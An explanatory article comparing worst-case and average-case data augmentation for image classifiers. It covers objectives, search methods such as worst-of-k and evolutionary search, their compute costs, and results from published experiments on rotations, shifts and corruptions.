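# Worst-Case and Average-Case Data Augmentation for Robustness to Unseen Image Transformations

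## What do worst-case and average-case augmentation optimise?

Data augmentation enlarges a machine learning training set with altered copies of its examples. For images, typical alterations are small rotations, contrast changes, and blur, which change the pixels but not the correct label. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, give the example of a cat that is still a cat after moving slightly within the frame.

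Average-case augmentation trains a classifier on randomly altered copies of its training images, while worst-case augmentation looks for the altered copy that the classifier currently handles worst and trains on that one. Chen and colleagues trace random alteration back at least to 1992, and *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) cites work from 2008 that had already extended worst-case training to rotations and translations. The choice between the two methods matters most for image changes that were absent from training, since nobody can list in advance everything that a camera, a compression program or the weather will do to a picture.

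### Classifiers, loss and training

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a probability for each label from the image's pixels and return the most probable one. Training a network means searching for good values of its parameters, the many adjustable numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities.

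The search measures error on a single image by the loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 2% gives about 3.9. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average loss over all training images. Each step takes a new batch of images, computes which way to change the parameters to lower the loss on that batch, and changes them slightly in that direction.

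Random augmentation changes this loop only by applying a freshly drawn transformation to every image in the batch before each step. Chen and colleagues show that the update computed from one random copy is, on average, the update that would lower the loss averaged over all possible copies. The loop therefore works towards lowering that larger average, even when there are infinitely many possible copies.

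### The transformation set

The transformation set is the collection of image changes, with their permitted strengths, that training or testing may use. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size. To search this set exhaustively, they tested 31 angles and five positions along each axis, for a total of 775 combinations. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, worked with a far larger set, based on operations such as brightness, contrast and greyscale conversion. Their 211 settings can form more than 400 billion chains of five.

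Every transformation in the set should leave the correct label unchanged. Volpi and Murino state this requirement (an ideal labeller would give the same answer before and after), but their search does not enforce it; they rely on having picked mild operations. A transformation that wipes out the object does more harm in worst-case augmentation, because a search for the highest loss will keep selecting it, whereas it has only a small weight in an average over hundreds of transformations.

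### Three objectives

Write $L_i(T)$ for the loss of a given network on training image $i$ after transformation $T$, and let there be $n$ images. Average-case augmentation minimises

$$\text{average case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{T \sim Q}\left[L_i(T)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the probability distribution from which training draws its transformations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean under $Q$. The expression averages over transformations for each image, then over images.

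"Worst case" can mean two different things, depending on whether all images must share a transformation. If they must, the objective is

$$\text{shared worst case} = \max_{T} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(T)$$

which is the maximum over transformations of the mean over images. Volpi and Murino search for a transformation of this kind, one that damages accuracy most when applied to a whole set of images. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, study the same objective mathematically. If each image may have its own hardest transformation, the maximum moves inside the sum:

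$$\text{per-example worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{T} L_i(T)$$

The worst-case objective is the mean over images of the maximum loss over transformations. Engstrom and colleagues and Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, try to minimise this objective. Both approximate the maximum by worst-of-k, which draws a few random transformations of each image and keeps the one with the highest loss.

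Montasser and colleagues explain the difference between the shared and per-example worst cases in terms of an attacker. In the shared case, the attacker must commit to a transformation before seeing the test images, whereas the per-example attacker is stronger because it can look at each image before choosing.

The average-case objective requires a choice of $Q$, which sets how often each transformation occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, want these weights to approximate real-world frequencies, but those are rarely known, and for a finite set the usual choice is to make every transformation equally likely. Both worst-case objectives take a maximum instead, which depends only on which transformations are in the set, so the choice of set matters more than it does for the average-case objective.

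For any fixed network, and any $Q$ that draws from the same set, the three values stand in a fixed order:

$$\text{average case} \;\le\; \text{shared worst case} \;\le\; \text{per-example worst case}$$

Each transformation has a mean loss over images. The average case is a weighted mean of these losses and the shared worst case is the largest of them, so the average case cannot exceed the shared worst case. The per-example worst case is the mean over images of the highest loss that any transformation reaches on each image. The transformation that attains the shared worst case has a loss no higher than this on each image, so the shared worst case cannot exceed the per-example worst case. The two worst cases are equal when one transformation has the highest loss on every image.

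The order applies to the objectives' values for a single network with fixed parameters. It does not rank the networks that training produces, and a higher value does not make an objective better or worse to train on. Under some conditions, the same network minimises all three objectives.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a network's losses on one image under five equally likely transformations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 4.0. The mean is 1.0 and the maximum is 4.0. With only one image, the shared and per-example worst cases are the same. Under cross-entropy, the four smaller losses correspond to probabilities between about 61% and 90% for the correct label. A loss of 4.0 corresponds to a probability below 2%, which guarantees a wrong answer in a ten-class problem.

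Now suppose a change of parameters would cut the largest loss from 4.0 to 3.0 and raise each of the others by 0.3. The losses become 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 3.0. The maximum falls by a quarter, but the mean rises from 1.0 to 1.04, so the change is better by the worst-case objective and worse by the average-case one. The hardest case contributes 4.0 of the original total of 5.0, but the mean also includes the other four losses. As Gong and colleagues note, the gradient of the maximum (the direction of the nudge) is the gradient for the worst copy, so the other copies have no influence on a step until one of them becomes the worst.

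The second example shows how the two kinds of worst case differ. It has two images and two equally likely transformations, and the network gets each image wrong under a different transformation. Each entry is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

| | Rotation | Blur | Mean for the image | Worst for the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Image B | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
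| Mean over both images | 50% | 50% | **50%** | **100%** |

The average error is 50%. Applying rotation to both images gives 50% error, as does applying blur, so the shared worst case is also 50%. The per-example worst case is 100%, because each image has some transformation that causes the network to make an error. A network can therefore have no higher error under a shared search than under random draws, even when a separate search for each image would find an error on every one.

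### Measures of accuracy

Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly. Clean accuracy is accuracy on untransformed images. Random-transformation accuracy is accuracy when each image receives one randomly drawn transformation. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every transformation tried, and it corresponds to the per-example objective.

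These measures can differ greatly. Engstrom and colleagues used their set of rotations and shifts to measure all three on networks given only standard training on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

| Dataset | Clean | Random transformation | Worst case over the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
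| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified about three in five images after a random rotation and shift, but for 97% of the images it failed on at least one of the 775 combinations tested. Testing ten random combinations per image instead of all 775 raised the same network's worst-case accuracy from about 3% to 20.1%, so a worst-case figure means little without the number of transformations tested.

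Some authors report the shared version instead. Volpi and Murino found chains of five colour operations that, applied identically to every CIFAR-10 test image, lowered the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks from 94.6% to 56.5% on average. Notation does not always distinguish the two versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe worst-case perturbations as tailored to the classifier, but their formula puts the minimum outside the average over images, so, read literally, it defines a shared worst case.

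### Degrees of "unseen"

An unseen transformation is one that training did not use, and it can be unseen to different degrees. In the mildest case, it is a stronger version of a transformation used in training. For example, a network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not cope with larger ones (Modas, 2022, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*).

An unseen distortion from a familiar family is further from the training data. Salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots) and uniform noise are both types of noise, and they look much alike to people. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that training on either did not make a network robust to the other, although networks consistently beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a similar result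 that training on one type of blur did not generalise to other types.

A new family of corruptions, such as fog for a network trained on noise, is even further from the training data. The standard test for this is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from 15 corruptions in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression), each at five strengths. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark would then no longer measure how a network responds to new ones.

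For many current models that condition no longer holds. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Models trained on them have been exposed to most ImageNet-C corruptions even if nobody added them deliberately, so a high score may reflect exposure more than generalisation. Their replacement benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics made of other pictures. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, it is about 70 from the web-scale dataset LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Whether a transformation is unseen therefore depends on the training set, and older results from networks trained only on ImageNet are cleaner experiments in this respect.

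### Why a new dataset is a further test

All the tests so far alter existing images. A test set collected separately can differ in its objects and their poses, backgrounds and lighting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They applied no transformations, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy almost exactly matched the original results. The drop seems to come from subtle differences in how people selected the images, which rotations and contrast changes don't reproduce.

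*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. It found that robustness to artificial alterations often gave little or no robustness to shifts between real datasets, which is a good reason to consider the two kinds of result separately.

Researchers disagree about how much datasets differ in content. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained networks to guess which of three web-scale collections an image came from. Accuracy was 82.0% on the original images, 73.2% on object outlines alone and 63.8% on one-sentence captions, compared with 33.3% by chance. This suggests that the collections differ in shape and subject matter as well as in colour and texture. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute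 much of such performance to image resolution, because the collections differ in native size and resizing leaves traces that a network can pick up. When they grouped images by features that are much less sensitive to these traces, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. Their finding lowers the estimate of how much content differs, but not to zero, because grouping detects only the differences that dominate the features, and captions are text, so they can't contain resizing traces.

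Formally, one could call even a new dataset a transformation. Montasser and colleagues cite a theorem that, under mild assumptions, for any two image distributions, some map turns one into the other. But that map need not preserve labels or resemble anything in a practical transformation set.

### The intuition for each side

The case for hard transformations is that they expose what the network lacks. In the five-loss example, a random draw lands four times out of five on a copy that the network already labels correctly. Gong and colleagues make the point precisely for small random noise of size $\sigma$ added to the pixels. Taking the worst of $m$ noisy copies is approximately the same as training on the original image with a penalty:

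$$\text{worst of } m \text{ copies} \approx L + c\,\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert, \qquad c \text{ proportional to } \sigma\sqrt{\log m}$$

Here $\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert$ measures how steeply the loss changes as the pixels change. The penalty encourages the loss to stay flat around each image, which could help with changes that weren't sampled. Averaging over the copies produces no such term, because the upward and downward effects of the noise cancel to first order. The derivation requires noise centred on the original image, and rotations and colour shifts may not meet this condition.

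The argument for random transformations is that they cover a wider range of image changes, and ones that a deployed classifier is likely to encounter. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* argues that the scenario assumed by earlier worst-case methods is very unlikely in practice. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that pixel-level adversarial training treats all perturbations alike and so tends to overcompensate for rare ones. They also argue that plain averaging leaves networks too sensitive to small perturbations. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) recommends that a new augmentation first fill the region around each original image densely, which a search for the single highest loss does not tend to do.

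However, broader augmentation has not always improved generalisation. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) observes that random augmentation takes little compute and produces varied images, but generalises less well than methods that choose their transformations. It proposes that very different copies of the same image pull the parameters in conflicting directions, so training on one copy partly undoes what the network learned from another. It reports better generalisation after borrowing algorithms from continual learning, a field that aims to prevent networks from forgetting what they learned earlier. If the explanation is right, a better training procedure would reduce some of random augmentation's shortfall without any search for hard cases.

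## How is the hardest transformation found during training?

Worst-case augmentation uses the transformation with the highest loss, and that transformation changes as the network learns. A rotation that causes an error in one epoch (one pass through the training images) may not cause one in the next, so the search has to be repeated at every training step or at least every few epochs. The search's computation consists mainly of forward passes, each of which turns one image into label probabilities, from which the loss is calculated. Search methods differ mostly in how many forward passes they use and how they choose which transformed images to test.

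### Grid search

Grid search divides each parameter of a transformation into evenly spaced values, tests every combination and keeps the one with the highest loss. The grid of rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used takes 775 forward passes per image. They used it to measure worst-case accuracy but ruled it out for training, where it would multiply the training time by a factor close to the size of the grid. Grids also grow quickly with the number of parameters. Adding ten levels of brightness to this grid would give 7,750 combinations.

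### Worst-of-k sampling

Worst-of-k replaces the grid with a few random draws. One training step looks like this:

```
for each image x with label y in the batch:
    draw k random transformations T_1, ..., T_k
    compute the network's loss on T_1(x), ..., T_k(x)
    keep the copy with the highest loss
average the losses of the kept copies
change the parameters slightly to lower this average
```

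Engstrom and colleagues set k to 10. Only the last line needs a gradient. The search uses just the network's outputs, so it works for any transformation a computer can apply.

Some arithmetic shows how close this comes to the true maximum. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all transformations count as hard for a given image. The chance that $k$ independent draws include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

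Ten draws therefore include at least one of the hardest fifth of transformations about 89% of the time, but one of the hardest hundredth only about 10% of the time. A 90% chance of drawing one of the hardest hundredth takes 230 draws.

Ranking all transformations by loss, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, gives another measure of the same thing. The $k$ draws land at random points on this scale and divide it into $k+1$ gaps of equal average length, so the highest draw lies at $k/(k+1)$ on average. The last column of the table shows worst-of-k applied to the earlier example of an image with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 4.0 under five equally likely transformations.

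| k | Chance of hitting hardest fifth | Chance of hitting hardest hundredth | Average rank of highest draw | Expected loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 36% | 2% | 0.67 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 67% | 5% | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 0.91 | 3.62 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.99 | 4.00 |

With k = 1, worst-of-k is ordinary random augmentation. As k grows, it approaches the per-example worst case. In between, it minimises a weighted average in which a transformation at rank $u$ has weight $k\,u^{k-1}$:

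$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{highest of } k \text{ losses}\right] = \int_0^1 k\,u^{k-1}\,L(u)\,du$$

Here $L(u)$ is the loss at rank $u$. For k = 10, the hardest transformation counts ten times as much as under random augmentation, and one in the middle of the ranking counts about 2% as much. Worst-of-10 training therefore emphasizes hard transformations, but it rarely trains on a failure that occurs only in a tiny part of the set.

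Such failures are common. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few harmful grid points, though a significant minority failed on at least a fifth of the grid. Ten draws will catch nearly all of that minority but miss many of the other images.

### Gradient ascent on the transformation's parameters

Unlike random sampling, gradient ascent uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It starts from a random angle and shift, computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves the parameters a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. If a step leaves the permitted range, the algorithm moves the parameters back to the nearest permitted values. The method requires access to the network's internals and a transformation whose output varies smoothly with its parameters. Rotation meets the second requirement if the program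 interpolates between neighbouring pixels.

Gradient ascent is the standard method in pixel-level adversarial training and works well there. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether it also works for rotations and shifts, using 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range. The table shows how accurate ordinarily trained networks remained under each search, so lower accuracy means a stronger search.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
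|---|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random draws worked better than 200 steps of gradient ascent on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradient ascent did no better than a single random transformation, even though it started from one. The step size may partly explain these results, which come from a single setting.

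Engstrom and colleagues explain this mainly by the shape of the loss surface. They plotted the loss of several images against angle and shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low. Gradient ascent climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is close to zero and gives no useful direction. For a given image, the angles that caused errors were often scattered across the range, with safe angles between them. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) shows a traffic sign that a network classifies correctly until it is rotated by one degree.

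Pixel-level changes also produce a surface with many peaks, but earlier work found that these peaks have similar heights, so it matters little which one the search reaches. An image has thousands of pixel values to adjust, whereas a rotation with a shift has three parameters. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having so few dimensions makes poor peaks such an obstacle.

A weak search also distorts evaluation. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations and shifts was 85.9% accurate on transformations found by gradient ascent but only 58.9% accurate on those found by grid search. Testing with gradient ascent alone would have overestimated its worst-case accuracy by 27 points.

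### Three ways to search a learned transformation

Unlike rotation, turning a sunny photograph into a snowy one has no simple formula. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) learn such transformations from data. They train a separate network, which they call a model of natural variation, on two unlabelled collections of images, such as traffic signs with and without snow. The collections need not show the same signs. The trained model takes an image and a short list of numbers that control how the snow looks, two for small images and eight for larger ones. The hardest snow for an image can then be found by searching over these numbers.

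Their three training algorithms differ only in how they choose these numbers:

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random settings for each image and trains on all k copies.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws k random settings and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) takes k steps of gradient ascent on the numbers and trains on the result.

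All three methods also train on the original image, with an adjustable weight. MDA is average-case augmentation, while MRT approximates the worst case by sampling and MAT approximates it using gradients.

The paper's text describes MRT as a search for each image, but its pseudocode selects transformations for the whole batch at once. In each of k rounds, it draws a separate setting for every image and adds up the losses across the batch. It then trains on all the settings from the round with the highest total. This differs from a shared worst case because the images receive different transformations, and from a per-example worst case because an image may have received a harder transformation in a round that was not selected.

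The difference is large, because hard and easy draws mostly cancel out within a batch. For 64 images that each have the five losses in the earlier example, a random draw gives a mean loss of 1.0, and choosing the worst of ten draws separately for each image gives 3.6. Choosing the round with the highest total loss out of ten gives only about 1.3. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, MRT was much closer to random augmentation than its description suggests, and similar results from MRT and MDA are weak evidence about worst-case training. MAT does not have this problem. It also uses the batch's total loss, but changing the numbers for one image affects only that image's term in the total, so the gradient steps search separately for each image's hardest transformation.

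Robey and colleagues varied k on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training on dark images and testing on bright ones. Raising k from 1 to 20 increased MRT's accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2% and reduced MDA's from 81.7% to 80.3%. With k = 1 the pseudocode for the two algorithms is identical, so the half-point difference between their scores there is a rough measure of the noise. MAT scored 81.9% with one gradient step and between 75.6% and 79.9% with more. One interpretation they offer is that additional steps find more challenging conditions, in which case a better search lowered accuracy on this test.

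### Evolutionary search

Gradients are of no use when the search must choose between separate operations, such as sharpening or converting to greyscale. Evolutionary search can handle such choices and, unlike random sampling, builds on earlier successes. Volpi and Murino use it in their search for the shared worst case among chains of colour operations. They start with a population of ten random chains and measure the network's accuracy when they apply each chain to a whole sample of images. Each new generation then takes three steps:

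1. **Selection** picks chains as parents, with a probability inversely proportional to the accuracy that remains. A chain that leaves 20% accuracy is four times as likely to become a parent as one that leaves 80%.
2. **Crossover** cuts two parents at the same random position and swaps the ends. "Brighten, sharpen, add red" and "raise contrast, reduce colour, add blue" might produce "brighten, reduce colour, add blue".
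3. **Mutation** replaces each operation with a random one, with a probability of 10%.

After the last generation, the algorithm returns the most harmful chain from the entire run. With a population of $P$ and $K$ further generations, it takes $P(K+1)$ evaluations, each of which runs the network on every image in the sample.

On MNIST, the worst of 10,000 random three-operation chains reduced average accuracy to 16.0%. Evolutionary search reduced it to 12.2%, but this was the best of six runs of 1,000 evaluations each, so the search took 6,000 evaluations in total. The speed of each run is better evidence of the search's efficiency. After about 310 evaluations, the average run had pushed accuracy below a level that fewer than one in a thousand random chains reach. By the formula above, 310 random draws would reach that level at most about 27% of the time.

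Evolutionary search's advantage over random search grew with the size of the set of transformations. Volpi and Murino also attacked a face detection program without using its internals. The program initially found 87.8% of faces. With chains of three operations, random search reduced the detection rate to 78.9% and evolutionary search to 70.5%. With chains of five, random search reached 51.6% and evolutionary search 17.4%, even though random search used 15,000 evaluations and the six evolutionary runs used about 6,000 in total. The evolutionary results varied widely between samples of faces, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

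Volpi and Murino use the search in training by keeping a growing list of transformations. The list initially contains only "leave the image unchanged", and each training image receives a random entry from it. At regular intervals, the algorithm searches for the chain of transformations that currently harms the network's performance most and adds it to the list. Old entries remain, so the network continues to train on chains that were once hard.

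This search takes little compute. In the MNIST experiment, the algorithm searched once every 10,000 parameter updates, with 110 evaluations on 1,000 images. This averages 11 additional forward passes per update regardless of batch size, whereas worst-of-10 needs ten for each image in the batch. However, a shared search can overlook transformations that each harm only a few images.

### Sensei: a separate evolutionary search for each image

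Gao and colleagues use evolutionary search to look for the hardest transformation of each training image. Running a full search for every image at every step would be far too slow, so their tool, Sensei, spreads the search over all of training. Each image has its own small population of transformations, which evolves by one generation per epoch.

Sensei trains on the original images in the first epoch. After that, it creates new candidate transformations for each image by crossover or mutation, discards any outside the permitted ranges, and computes the network's loss on the rest. It trains on the candidate with the highest loss and keeps the hardest ones as parents for the next epoch. It applies every candidate to the original image, so distortions do not build up. Unlike worst-of-10, which starts over each epoch, Sensei can use the same ten forward passes to test transformations near those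 that were recently hard. This helps only if hard transformations tend to stay hard as the network's parameters change.

The results suggest that Sensei's guided search improves robustness more than worst-of-10 training. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on 15 networks and five datasets, including traffic signs, clothing and faces. With rotation, shifts and shear (slanting the image), average worst-case accuracy was 75.3% after worst-of-10 training and 79.9% with Sensei. For the 13 networks that they also trained with zoom, brightness and contrast, the averages were 59.4% and 66.0%. Sensei scored higher in every comparison, by 1.6 to 11.9 percentage points. As with Volpi and Murino's chains, the guided search had a larger advantage when the set of transformations was larger. All these tests used the same kinds of transformation as training.

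Gao and colleagues also tested whether the search needs to continue during training. They trained networks normally, generated as many variants as Sensei would have tried, added the hardest ones to the training data and trained for five more epochs. On CIFAR-10 this gave 43.7% worst-case accuracy, compared with 70.7% for Sensei. Five epochs is a short time to learn from the new images, so part of the gap may come from the schedule rather than from searching only once.

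Increasing the population from 3 to 10 raised worst-case accuracy by 5 to 6 points on the three networks tested. Increasing it from 10 to 30 added only about 1 to 2 points and made training take nearly three times as long.

### What each search costs

Ordinary training uses one forward pass per image and one backward pass to compute the gradient. If the two passes take equally long, counting them gives the following relative times for a training step.

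| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Gradient ascent, 10 steps | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Grid of 775 | 775 | 1 | 388 |

Engstrom and colleagues estimate that worst-of-10 training takes roughly six times as long as standard training. Sensei evaluates the same number of candidates per epoch, and Gao and colleagues measured its training time at 5.6 to 6.0 times the standard when it skipped no images. The ratio is lower if backward passes are slower than forward passes. If they take twice as long, for example, worst-of-10 would take four times as long as standard training.

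A variant called Sensei-SA can save time by skipping an image while the loss on it and on its candidate transformations stays below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 took an average of 192 minutes to train and reached 65.8% worst-case accuracy, Sensei took 158 minutes and reached 70.7%, and Sensei-SA took 120 minutes and reached 69.4%. On the face dataset, where the task was to predict age, Sensei-SA saved no time because hardly any images became easy enough to skip.

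These ratios apply only if transforming images adds almost no training time. This is a reasonable assumption for rotations, which the main processor can prepare while the graphics card trains the network, but not for learned transformations. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small traffic-sign classifier with MDA, MRT and MAT, using ten samples for MRT and ten gradient steps for MAT. MAT took longest, followed by MRT and then MDA. Even MDA, with a single random draw, took longer than pixel-level adversarial training with ten gradient steps, probably because the network that generates snow or rain is much larger than the classifier and therefore slow to run. MAT must also compute gradients through both networks at every step.

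Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found limited benefits from the extra computation. In the most severe snow, the best versions of MDA and MAT did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy. In the most severe rain, MAT was more accurate (70.2% compared with 66.1% for MDA), but the match between confidence and accuracy again did not differ significantly. With only five training runs per method, the tests could have missed small effects. They also tried starting gradient ascent from the worst of ten random draws, which should help it avoid low peaks. This took more computation than MAT alone and was no better in the most severe conditions.

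## What happens to accuracy on the transformations used in training?

Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts takes about six times as long as training on a single random one. When Engstrom and colleagues tested models on the same transformations used in training, worst-of-10 training gave much higher worst-case accuracy than random augmentation on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also gave higher accuracy on untransformed and randomly transformed images, even though random augmentation trains for typical cases. Part of the ImageNet gap probably comes from a difference in training recipes. Later work found that penalizing inconsistent predictions gives much of the same benefit without searching for the worst transformation.

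### Rotations and shifts on three datasets

Engstrom and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and larger ResNets, a standard design for image recognition, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Random augmentation and worst-of-10 training both used the same range of transformations as the test, which was rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts. The table compares both methods with standard training and reports worst-case accuracy over the grid of 775 combinations.

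| Dataset | Training | Clean | Random transformation | Worst case over the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| | Random | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| | Random | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
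| | Random | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by 56 points, and worst-of-10 training added another 10. On ImageNet, random augmentation barely changed worst-case accuracy, while worst-of-10 training raised it by 21 points.

The results on random transformations are more surprising. On test images, worst-of-10 training beat random augmentation by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on ImageNet. Random augmentation minimises the average loss over these transformations, so it should do at least as well as any other method on the training images, if the search for parameters succeeds. The results suggest that training on harder transformed copies helps a network generalise to new images, or makes good parameters easier to find.

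Each of these networks was trained on a single dataset. Current vision models are usually pretrained on much larger datasets, which can change both their clean accuracy and their robustness. The table is therefore useful for comparing training methods, but not for estimating how often a current model fails on rotated images.

### A probable confound on ImageNet

The ten-point gap in clean accuracy on ImageNet is suspiciously large compared with the 1.3-point gap on CIFAR-10. The results for shifts without rotation suggest a reason. Worst-case accuracy over shifts was 60.4% after standard training and 61.2% after worst-of-10 training, but only 45.7% after random augmentation, even though that training included the same shifts.

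Engstrom and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network without random cropping, a standard augmentation that cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it. That network's worst-case accuracy over shifts was 45.2%, almost the same as with random augmentation. The random-augmentation runs therefore seem to have left out cropping, and the worst-of-10 runs seem to have included it. This is an inference from the accuracies, although the paper describes the rotations and shifts as an addition to the standard augmentation.

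If it is right, the confound is large. Leaving out cropping lowered ordinary training's clean accuracy by 5.2 points and its worst-case accuracy over the full grid by 14.9 points. Subtracting these from the gaps between random augmentation and worst-of-10 training would leave a gap of about 5 points in each. This estimate is crude because the effects of cropping and rotation may not add up, but the 20-point gap in worst-case accuracy is not reliable evidence that training on hard transformations helps.

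This anomaly does not appear on CIFAR-10, where random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy over shifts from 66.2% to 79.0% and worst-of-10 training raised it to 83.0%.

A separate group, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), also reproduced the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They gave every method 80,000 parameter updates and averaged five training runs. Worst-case accuracy rose from 58.3% with random augmentation to 71.0% with worst-of-10, and clean accuracy rose from 89.9% to 91.8%. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, worst-case accuracy rose from 82.6% to 90.4% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 96.0%.

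In the preprint of the same work, Yang and colleagues report a similar gap in worst-case accuracy, 28.5% against 38.2%, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes. They also tested some networks on a finer grid of 7,500 combinations instead of the usual 775. The finer grid lowered the worst-case accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with worst-of-10 by only about two points, so the usual grid misses few failures.

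### The effect of black edges

On CIFAR-10, both kinds of augmentation produced networks that were about one percentage point more accurate on randomly rotated and shifted images than on the original ones. The likely cause is that the networks trained almost entirely on images with black edges, which the originals lack. Rotating or shifting an image leaves empty space at its edges, and Engstrom and colleagues filled this space with black pixels.

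Rotating or shifting a picture leaves empty edges, which can be filled with black or with a mirror image of the neighbouring part of the picture. With random augmentation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% with black edges and 92.3% with mirrored ones, which is close to the 92.6% of standard training. Most of the loss in clean accuracy under random augmentation therefore seems to come from the black edges, and very little from the rotations and shifts themselves.

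The filling also had a large effect on robustness:

| Edges in training | Clean | Worst case, black edges | Worst case, mirrored edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90.3% | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| Mirrored | 92.3% | 41.5% | 54.0% |
| Randomly either | 91.8% | 57.0% | 52.6% |

A network trained on one filling lost 12 to 19 points of worst-case accuracy when tested on the other, even though the angles and shifts were the same. Mixing the two during training nearly eliminated this loss. So the angle alone does not fully specify a "30-degree rotation", and testing the same rotations with different image-processing code may already test an unseen transformation.

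### A wider training range and voting at test time

An image rotated by 30 degrees is at the edge of the training range, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts a third larger than before, while keeping the test unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this raised worst-case accuracy by 2.8 points for random augmentation and 2.0 points for worst-of-10. These gains are much smaller than the ten points from switching from random augmentation to worst-of-10 at the original range.

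On ImageNet, the wider range lowered the worst-case accuracy of worst-of-10 training from 52.8% to 50.2% and its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%. This is possibly because the range of each of the three parameters was a third wider, which makes the set of combinations about 2.4 times as large. About 58% of random draws then fall outside the test range, and worst-of-10 probably tends to select the most extreme of them.

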